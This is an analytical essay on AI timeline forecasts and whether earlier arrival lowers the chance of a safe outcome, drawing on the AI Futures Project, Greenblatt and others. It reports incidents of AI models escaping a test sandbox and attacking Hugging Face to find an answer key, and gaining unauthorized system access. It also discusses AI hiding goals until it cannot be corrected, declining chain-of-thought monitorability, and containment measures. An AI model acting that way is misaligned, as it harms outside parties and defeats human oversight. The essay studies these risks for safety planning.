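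The growth rate therefore matters more, and it comes largely from the same staff surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months, or every three and a half after a correction for one unusually strong model. This growth rate is still right if employees always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, but it is too high if they exaggerate more as enthusiasm spreads through the company. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

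The third trend is revenue. Lifland and colleagues relate the leading AI company's annual revenue to a combined benchmark score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it can grow for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a company devoting more of its chips to serving customers. Fast revenue growth also tends to end. In December 2025 leading AI companies had revenue of roughly $20 billion, growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. If growth fell to twofold a year, that would take until about 2038.

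Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he chose the uncertain inputs to all three. The authors tried not to look at results while choosing, but they admit they may have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their existing views.

### The revisions since AI 2027

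| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (AI 2027) | TED-AI in 2028 | TED-AI in 2031 | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029, TED-AI at the end of 2030 | Automated Coder in early 2032, TED-AI at the start of 2035 | Changes to the model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | New evidence |
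| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods and some new evidence |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | New evidence |

Lifland told AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about AI 2027, that the year in the scenario's title had been close to the most likely single year. It was never a median for the whole team. It was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but his median had moved later by the time they published, and moving the story to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. A most likely year can come well before a median because a timeline has a long tail of later dates. Several newspapers then compared the old most likely year with the new model's median and reported a longer delay than had occurred, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).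 Some also mistook a date based on Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view.

The lengthening in December 2025 was mostly a repair. With Lifland's settings, the old model's date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was January 2027, and the new model's was December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides those five years as follows:

- About two years came from a smaller speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research, and it also contained a bug.
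- About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.
- About one year came from new estimates of other quantities, including 0.6 years because measured time horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

Only the 0.6 years clearly reflects a new measurement of AI progress. Lifland's own forecast moved much less than the model's, because he had distrusted the old model and put his median for a superhuman coder at 2030.

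New evidence drove most of Kokotajlo's April 2026 revision to his forecast for an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a new version of METR's measurements and strong results from the latest models, which led him to shorten his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, also impressed him so much that he cut the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. With a constant doubling time, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of his total revision, although it changed his estimate of what the milestone requires, not of how fast AI was improving.

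The August changes partly cancelled out. The forecast began to account for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. But Lifland also assumed that research taste improves faster, based on an evaluation that has not yet been published.

Both men's medians have moved a long way, in both directions. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was about 2070. It fell to 2030 by late 2020 and to 2027 by the end of 2022, then rose to the end of 2030. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035.

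### Measuring reality against AI 2027

AI 2027 contains dated predictions, so it can also be compared with what has happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August the estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were combined. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, while a pace of 60% would mean early 2028.

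The combined pace doesn't show that some predictions missed. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. The largest error was in public attention to AI, which had not risen on the survey the authors chose. Public attention doesn't make AI improve faster, so that miss is weak evidence about the timeline, and including it probably made progress look slower than it was. Part of the shortfall was also a correction to the starting point, because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began.

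### The November 2026 revision

METR then spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. The August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive of the group.

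A 1.7x speedup in a company's overall AI progress is more impressive than a 1.7x speedup in its coding. If its engineers code 1.7 times as fast but have the same number of chips for experiments, its overall progress speeds up by less than 1.7x.

All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher was the end of 2028.

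The new dates come from several simple extrapolations. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028, and a straight-line projection of research taste gives July or September 2027. The forecasters also kept only their model's simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 moved the date later.

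The filtered model is the weakest of these methods. With Kokotajlo's settings, it discards more than 96% of the simulations, which may mean the model is wrong in a way no filtering can fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion. The simpler extrapolations agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on data from Anthropic. METR's estimate is also imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3x and 3x. At 1.3x, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 1.2x, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

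The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but slightly too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. He also asks why so many people needed METR's report to change their minds, when Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their work was going. By conservation of expected evidence, anyone who expected METR to confirm what the companies said should have made most of the revision before the report came out.

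### Forecasts that leave politics out

Until August 2026 the project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary documents implied that they did, but some authors assumed that they did not. Lifland and colleagues then decided that every forecast would assume progress as fast as technically feasible. The November dates rest on the same assumption. Christiano's most recent forecast also assumes no slowdown. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports it as a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

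An estimate of safety that uses these dates needs to account for politics separately, and only once. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI could automate its own research by the end of 2028 if nobody interfered, and a 25% chance that governments prevent this until after that date. If the two are independent, the chance that it happens by then is 45% (0.6 × 0.75). A second forecaster who mistakes the 45% for a purely technical forecast and reduces it by a quarter again gets 34%, which counts the political delay twice. The second forecaster will believe there is more time than there is, and will probably overestimate the chance of a safe outcome.

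Readers can also make the opposite mistake of treating the 60% as a prediction of what will happen, which assumes that governments will do nothing. Forecasts from before August 2026 are especially hard to use, because each author may have meant something different, and part of any change since then may come from the new definition.

### Greenblatt and the tasks AI can check for itself

Greenblatt also shortened his timelines in early 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He writes that his forecasts probably leave out aggressive government action to slow AI but include ordinary regulation.

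Several new models in a row had beaten Greenblatt's expectations, and he had watched AI systems complete software projects that would take a person months or years. Checking whether such programs work is easy and inexpensive. An AI can write tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat this until its budget runs out, so poor decisions along the way do little harm. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's, but they were around 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. Each doubling of the horizon on these tasks also seemed to come faster than the last, which supports the AI Futures Project's side of the argument with the physicist.

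Greenblatt did not go higher because most AI research is different. Experiments can be very expensive, and someone has to decide which are worth running. When he set an AI to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimized heavily, it made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week, mostly through small adjustments. He thought AI systems' taste and judgment were improving much more slowly than their other abilities, and that at the current rate they would take at least several years to match the taste of the best human experts.

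Greenblatt also warns that subtracting one milestone's median date from another's makes takeoff look slower than the forecaster believes it will be. His median for AI systems becoming more valuable to AI research than all the humans doing it was about three and a half years before his median for TED-AI. Yet he expected the wait between the two milestones to be only about 1.75 years if the first came before 2035. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, which pushes the later median further out.

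### Evidence on research taste

Greenblatt's main reason for caution may have weakened since then. P-Zero Research produced the unpublished evaluation that moved Lifland in August. According to Lifland and colleagues, its preliminary results put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with expert humans in research taste. In the AI Futures Project's model, research taste turns an Automated Coder into a Superhuman AI Researcher. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also took the result as a sign that the Automated Coder is closer, since AI that nears human taste sooner than expected will probably near human coding ability sooner too.

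Outsiders could not examine the evaluation in August, and it used tasks with verifiable results, on which AI tends to do best. Greenblatt also thinks that taste carries over poorly between fields. A model could therefore match experts on P-Zero's tasks and still choose badly among a company's most expensive experiments. Lifland raised his estimate of taste's rate of improvement by only about a tenth, and Kokotajlo kept his the same because it was already higher.

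The earliest of the November dates, the filtered model's February 2027, also depends on how good AI systems' research taste is. In the median simulation that fits METR's estimate, AI has the taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which is one reason the filtered model's date is several months earlier than the straight-line projection's. February 2027 is too soon if AI systems' taste outside easily checked tasks is still as poor as Greenblatt found it in early 2026.

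### Patel, Erdil and the feedback loop

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now believes that skill at well-defined problems will take AI far in AI research. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His change of view is notable because he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities, as he recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

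Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with high school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open problems, in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving things is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields to explore. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company will accept any method that makes training cheaper, even if nobody can explain it. An AI that searches tirelessly through ideas from neighboring fields could therefore be more useful to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

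The analogy is imperfect because a computer can check a proof cheaply, while a company may have to pay for a large training run to find out whether an idea works at full scale. Greenblatt's heavily optimized research task is also closer to AI research than any theorem is, and AI made little progress on it, though he was using models from early 2026. Patel's figures from inside the companies are more direct evidence, though they vary in strength. Anthropic reported that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported that its heaviest users' daily use of AI agents rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 over the summer, but this measures usage rather than results.

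Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In a debate with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could make enormous progress through better software alone, with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo expects that once AI has automated AI research, progress will speed up so much that current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will disappear fairly quickly.

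Ten doublings could take either 19 months or 13 years because of this same uncertainty, which better benchmark scores may not resolve. The research group Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, notes that people who expect the same scores can still have different timelines, because some of them think benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI. Its example is Lifland and Mechanize, a company that Erdil co-founded.

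*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, criticizes the field for having few forecasts whose outcomes are known and little independent checking of its influential models. Kokotajlo and Erdil have at least made predictions that people can check soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that AI that year will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

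## Why an earlier arrival usually lowers the chance of safety

Shorter timelines lower a forecaster's overall estimate of a safe outcome only if an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one.

### Kokotajlo's reply to Christiano

In 2022, Kokotajlo and Christiano discussed how much the date matters. Christiano had published a list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, who was far more pessimistic. He guessed that there was a 15% chance by 2030, and 40% by 2040, of a singularity, roughly the point at which AI transforms the whole world. He asked whether he should change anything on the list if he expected it sooner. Kokotajlo answered that most of the disagreements would survive. But he thought that someone who gave 50% to a singularity by 2030 should also expect:

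- a faster takeoff, with power more likely to end up in a single project
- less competent governments and societies, which would fail at an earlier stage
- less benefit from policy and from attempts at coordination
- less progress in alignment, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models
- a smaller chance of really useful warnings
- a significantly higher p(doom)

Kokotajlo then described the future he thought Christiano had in mind. In 2035, people are still in control and run huge bureaucracies of cheap, clever AI systems that lack a few key skills, such as pursuing long-term goals. These systems have caused some minor disasters. Policymakers know the arguments about AI risk, treaties probably exist, and ten times as many brilliant alignment researchers have at least five years' experience. The singularity is still five or more years away. Even for this fairly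 comfortable world, Kokotajlo said only that the chance of things going well was better than 50%. He did not expect this future, because he thought AI would come sooner and improve faster.

It is easy to count the reasons in this list twice. Clara, from the worked example, gave early arrival a lower chance of safety than late arrival. If she did so because early arrival leaves less time for research and warnings, her estimates already include these reasons, and she only needs to change the weights.

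Some items on the list accompany an early arrival but don't result from it. Suppose AI arrives in 2028 because it is easier to build than most people thought. It would then probably be easy to improve as well, so takeoff would be fast. A treaty that delayed AI until 2035 would not make it any harder to improve. Someone who learns that AI is coming early should therefore expect a faster takeoff, but a government considering a delay should count only the benefits that come from the extra time.

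Takeoff could be fast even if AI arrives late. Christiano put the chance of a singularity by 2040 at only 40%, but he thought that once AI had its first large effects, such as a 10% rise in GDP, a singularity would more likely follow within years than decades, and might follow within months.

### When extra years help

Extra years of safety research are valuable if findings about today's models also apply to later ones, and especially so if the field is growing. If alignment researchers do 25% more work each year, they will do 18 times as much in total over thirteen years as over three. Experience also takes time, since a researcher who enters the field at the end of 2026 will not have five years of it until the end of 2031. But the extra years matter much less if AI systems end up doing nearly all the useful research shortly before superintelligence.

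Institutions need time because they learn slowly. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how people might lose the ability to oversee AI. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarizes it. By December, the institute had found that some of the decline in oversight was happening faster than it had anticipated. A legislature that started drafting a law in response to the May report could easily still have been drafting it then. Extra years only help institutions that are paying attention, though, and ministers who regarded AI risk as science fiction would learn very little in a decade.

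A useful warning is an accident serious enough to frighten people but small enough to recover from. In summer 2026, an OpenAI model taking a very difficult hacking test broke out of its isolated test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answer key. Hugging Face noticed and told OpenAI. The longer AI systems remain capable of such accidents but incapable of taking over, the more warnings people will get. The length of that period depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the year it begins.

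Negotiators also need time. An early arrival rules out an agreement that would have taken five years to reach. The timing makes no difference if the rival governments would never have agreed, or if a shared scare would lead them to agree in six months.

### Why Kokotajlo thinks a few months are too few

In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argued against relying on AI systems to do alignment research so fast that the years before those systems arrive may hardly matter. He thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, even with AI's help, but that a US government determined to stay ahead of China could slow its own companies only by the length of their lead, which he takes to be a few months.

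His main reason is that some failures may stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. A clever AI with the wrong goals might realize that its makers would correct it, and behave well until they no longer could. Engineers normally fix software by watching it fail, but here they would see nothing wrong. More AI workers would speed up the repair of known faults without revealing the unknown ones.

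The best evidence that AI can do alignment work quickly is Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), in which Claude worked on ten categories of failure, one at a time, by searching the literature, proposing methods and training models. It found fixes for all ten that improved the benchmark scores without making the models less capable. This should slightly raise the chance of safety if AI arrives early, when human researchers would have little time to do the same work. But the evidence is limited because Claude's success depended on somebody having already built a test for each failure.

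Nobody has yet shown that a widely used AI system is hiding long-term plans, but how reassuring that is depends on how likely the monitoring is to detect such plans. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is hiding them, searches for them and finds none. If the search would catch 90% of such models, the probability drops to 4%. If it would catch only 10%, the probability is still 28%. The Hugging Face attack was easy to notice, but the model seems to have been aiming only for a high score on one test. Kokotajlo expects future systems to pursue goals that last for months or years, and an AI with such a goal would have more reason to wait before acting.

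He also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat some training with a different design. If four major training runs remain, each taking three months and having a 50% chance of needing one repeat, the total delay would average six months, with only a 31% chance of being three months or less. AI researchers that think a hundred times as fast as people cannot finish a training run a hundred times sooner on the same chips. The need to repeat training is the strongest part of the argument if faults come from a model's basic design or its original training data. The delays could be much shorter if developers can correct most faults with a little extra training at the end, or find them on small models first.

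Safety may also require developers to give up efficiency. Today's models do much of their reasoning in a chain of thought, which is text that people can read. A future model might instead pass its internal representations directly to its later self, in what is called neuralese. Kokotajlo imagines that neuralese is five times as efficient but that existing alignment techniques don't work on it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If a company's capacity grew at that rate, it would need about 16 months to make up for refusing to use neuralese. The fivefold figure is hypothetical, but even a twofold penalty would take seven months to make up.

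Kokotajlo's appeal to history is weaker. He asks when anyone has solved such a deep problem in three months, but nobody has had workers who think a hundred times as fast as people and could do 25 years of thinking in that time. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers working at that speed could solve alignment in a few years.

So he disagrees with the optimists mainly about whether the AIs doing the research will be trustworthy when the work begins. To make them trustworthy, he would have AI systems from different companies monitor each other, and have developers experiment with training methods until their models were reliably honest. He thinks this might take a couple of years and a huge investment. If AI companies had honest expert-level systems at the start, they might achieve a great deal in a few months.

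Kokotajlo's argument is about the last stretch before superintelligence, not the calendar date. A company that reached the same stage in 2035 and then raced would have the same few months left, but with more research to build on. His reasoning therefore supports a large difference in safety between racing and slowing down, and a smaller one between racing in 2028 and racing in 2035.

### Reasons an early arrival could be safer

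People respond better to dangers they can see. Engineers have little to work on when an escape is only imagined, but a real one leaves logs to study and puts pressure on their employer to act. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. AISI reported another a few days later. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed changes the company had made over the past month.

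If people work hard on safety only once AI is frightening, years long before it arrives contribute much less to safety than the same number of years near the end. Moving the forecast from 2045 to 2035 might then lower the chance of safety only slightly. But the August announcement also shows the limits of learning from accidents. Anthropic traced the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in documents about earlier models, but knowing about them had not been enough to prevent the incidents.

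Delay can also make a later race faster, because computing power accumulates in the meantime. Tom Davidson explains this in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a criticism of AI 2040. In that scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, the United States and China agree to hold back AI software from about 2030 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Davidson compares accumulating computing power during the delay to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings.

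In AI 2040, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes takeoff about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, takeoff would be 25 times as fast as without a deal, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, takeoff would be about 600 times as fast and would take less than a day. Companies would also have discovered powerful algorithms that the deal forbade them to use, so anyone who broke the deal could gain a large advantage almost at once.

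Davidson points out that this matters little to someone who thinks a race would almost certainly kill everyone, but a lot to someone who thinks the risk is low because a shortage of chips would prevent a very fast takeoff. The invented figures below show how much more reliable a delay has to be for the second person.

| Forecaster | Risk with no delay | Risk if the delay lasts | Risk if it collapses | Delay helps if the chance of collapse is below |
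|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 40% | 15% | 60% | 56% |
| Optimist | 10% | 5% | 40% | 14% |

Kokotajlo accepts the problem, and AI 2040 deals with it by putting each country's new data centers where the other could destroy them if the deal broke down. Davidson doubts that a government would detect cheating within days, or that it would destroy its rival's data centers knowing that it would lose its own. He leans towards freezing the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly, because it is easier to add chips later than to persuade anyone to destroy them. But with fewer chips, developers may have to rely on smaller models that reason in neuralese instead of large ones that reason in readable text.

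A stockpile of chips could also build up without a treaty. If AI is late because researchers are slow to find a crucial algorithm, many chips will already exist when they find it, and takeoff may be very fast. There will be no such stockpile if AI is late because chips are scarce. The possibility of a late but fast takeoff weakens Kokotajlo's point that shorter timelines imply a faster takeoff, but doesn't reverse it, because AI that is easy to build may still be easy to improve.

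### Monitoring and alignment in late 2026

Today's models do much of their reasoning in writing, so it might be better for powerful AI to arrive while people can still read that reasoning. But models are losing this advantage as they improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow.

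AI reasoning becomes unreadable as ability rises, so the reasoning of an AI capable of taking over would probably be hard to read whether it arrived in 2028 or 2035. An early arrival would therefore do little to preserve readability. A deliberate slowdown could preserve more of it, because companies could keep using less efficient designs whose reasoning people can read.

The decline in monitoring should lower the chance of safety only slightly, because AISI had already warned of it in May and the speed is the only new information. Clara last put the chance of safety at 50% if AI arrives early and politics are weak. If she thinks such a rapid decline is 20% more likely in worlds that end badly than in worlds that end safely, she should lower this to about 45%. She should lower her estimates for late arrival by less, because researchers would have more time to develop monitors that examine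 a model's internal activity.

Current alignment methods have held up better than some people expected. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned." If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus, an older model, would want on full reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future models, but if he is right about current ones, developers may start the final months with AI systems doing research that are already fairly honest, which would make an early arrival less dangerous than Kokotajlo fears.

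That depends on whether good behavior carries over to situations unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehavior then fell to about zero on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. This is mildly encouraging, and might justify raising Clara's 45% by a point or two. The same research is also a reason for caution about Claude's ten successful fixes, because a fix that raises a benchmark score may do little else. When the researchers trained models directly on cases like those in the test, the test scores improved, but the models did no better on separate audits.

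In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less encouraging overall assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This judgment covers much more than one experiment, so Clara should remove the point or two she added and perhaps subtract a few more. She should lower her figures for an early arrival most, because a superintelligence would face situations that no one had trained it for, and an early arrival would leave little time to find better methods.

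Lindsey's team has also shifted from seeking a full understanding of how AI models work to research likely to improve safety within 18 months. Smith and colleagues announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). If the teams changed course because they expect powerful AI soon, a later arrival would let them return to the deeper work, and short timelines are greatly reducing the chance of safety. If they did so because full understanding is too difficult, extra years would help less than many people assumed. Lindsey reports that full understanding has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. To the extent that difficulty prompted the change, Clara should also lower the chance of safety she assigns to a late arrival.

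## How much risk estimates fall under stronger political plans

Extra years before superintelligence help only if people use them well, which depends on political will. In October 2025, Greenblatt compared five plans to estimate how much difference political will makes.

### Greenblatt's five plans

| Plan | Who acts | Time gained for safety | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and take takeoff slowly |
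| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Make a concentrated effort on safety |
| C | The leading AI company, by using up its lead over rivals | 2 to 9 months | Work on alignment, then hand over quickly to AI systems, perhaps clumsily |
| D | A small team inside the company, perhaps ten people | Almost none | Use a little computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
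| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to increase political will |

The handover in Plans C and D is when a company lets AI systems do the remaining work of making their successors safe. Plan A allows this to be delayed until people have good reason to trust those systems, but under Plan C it has to happen within months, whether or not people are ready.

Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E, with B and C between A and D. Moving from E to D lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, even though it takes only about ten people and some computing power and gains almost no time. Moving from D to A lowers it by another 38 points but requires an international agreement and a decade of restraint. This helps explain why Greenblatt recommended working mainly on Plans C and D, where a lot depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

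To get an overall risk from such figures, a forecaster also needs a probability for each plan. Suppose a forecaster named Omar accepts Greenblatt's risks for A, D and E, and guesses 15% for B and 30% for C. He thinks Plan A is 10% likely, B 10%, C 20%, D 40% and E 20%. His overall risk of takeover is then 41.2%. If political news persuades him to move ten points of probability from D to B, the overall risk falls to 38.2%.

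The fall of 3 points is a tenth of the gap between Omar's risk estimates for Plans D and B, so it doesn't depend on the probabilities he gives the other plans. If he thought Plan B left a risk of 35%, the same news would lower his overall risk by only 1 point. It could lower it by more than 3.8 points only if he thought Plan B was safer than Greenblatt's original Plan A. Moving ten points of probability from Plan E to Plan D would also lower his overall risk by 3 points, so news that careless companies have set up small safety teams could matter as much to him as news that the US government will step in.

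### Why the estimate for Plan A rose

In 2026 Greenblatt, who worked on AI 2040 with the AI Futures Project, put the risk under Plan A at about 19%, up from an earlier estimate of about 7%. His estimate for Plan D was still about 45%, so the estimated reduction in risk from following Plan A instead of Plan D fell from about 84% to about 58%. The main reason seems to be that a risk as low as 7% requires governments to carry out the plan almost perfectly.

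If so, Greenblatt may have switched from estimating the risk under an ideal agreement to estimating it under one that real governments would run, without becoming any more pessimistic about AI. Anyone who used the 7% to forecast what a treaty would achieve should still revise it.

Raising Plan A's risk from 7% to 19% adds only 1.2 points to Omar's overall risk estimate, because he thinks Plan A is unlikely. The change matters more to someone deciding whether to campaign for a treaty. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A used to lower the overall risk by 3.8 points, and now lowers it by 2.6. Moving the same probability from Plan E to Plan D lowers it more, by 3 points, if the 75% risk estimate for Plan E still holds.

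The same letter can also refer to different plans in different lists. In AI 2040, Plan D means racing as fast as possible, and Plan C means slowing down only as far as the lead over China allows. Plan B adds an effort to hold China back, possibly by sabotaging its AI projects, which could start a war. Greenblatt's Plan B was a US government effort to gain a few years for safety, so a risk figure for Plan B in one list is for a different policy than Plan B in the other.

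### How AI 2040 would lower the risk

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends one version of Plan A and describes, year by year, what might follow, but does not predict that it will happen. In its scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived.

The most important part of the deal is a ban on letting AI systems improve AI at full speed. AI research stops for about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up inspections, and then continues at a cautious pace. It pauses again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. If nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause can go on indefinitely.

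The ban depends on knowing where the chips are. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains how this would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A handful of companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most sit in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant can supply. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and put them in data centers that both countries monitor. Some of the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments could start without it by sending people to check that the machines were unplugged, but customers couldn't use those machines in the meantime.

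AI systems at the level of human experts might still be untrustworthy, so the plan relies on guarding them. Alexander describes data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards who search visitors for USB drives. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do, and people test the defenses by trying to break them. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, but the hope is that they contain human-level systems long enough for people to make them trustworthy and set them to work on alignment.

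Companies must also publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centers, though conversations with customers stay private. Outside scientists can then find dangerous methods, and voters can see whether a company or president has given an AI a hidden political agenda. Publication also makes research less profitable, because rivals can use every discovery. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because it wants progress to come mainly from adding chips rather than from better algorithms. A commenter in the same discussion reported that Romeo, one of the scenario's authors, had conceded that regulation, not publication, would have to account for most of the slowdown.

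The third part of the plan is to spread AI widely, so that several companies in several countries reach similar abilities. Kokotajlo argues that without runaway AI research, no company or president could use a six-month lead to take over the world. Spreading AI mostly protects people from other people. It lowers the risk of AI takeover less directly, by giving every powerful AI rivals that can watch it. The authors seem fairly confident that their plan would produce many roughly equal AI systems. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, puts the chance that they are right at about 70%.

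Finally, the plan would keep new data centers within the rival's reach to make progress reversible. The United States might build its centers in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. Alternatively, each country could have a kill switch for the other's centers. The authors also prefer more chips to better algorithms because an algorithm, unlike a chip, can't be destroyed once people know it. Kokotajlo also suspects that new AI designs are more likely than more chips to break the methods that keep AI safe.

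### What could still go wrong

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions.

He most fears that regulators will approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe. He thinks this is most likely in the first years of the deal, when officials are inexperienced and scientists have had little time to study the systems. His second fear is that the deal will break down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI. The countries would then stop showing each other their research, suspect each other of racing, and probably start racing again.

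The 15% estimate seems too low to include the full risk of a breakdown. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the scenario's estimate of a 48% chance that the deal collapses or is badly weakened within ten years. If the risk of catastrophe returned to 50% after every such failure, failures alone would contribute 24 percentage points. For the total to be 15%, the risk after a failure could be at most 31%, even if a deal that lasted were perfectly safe.

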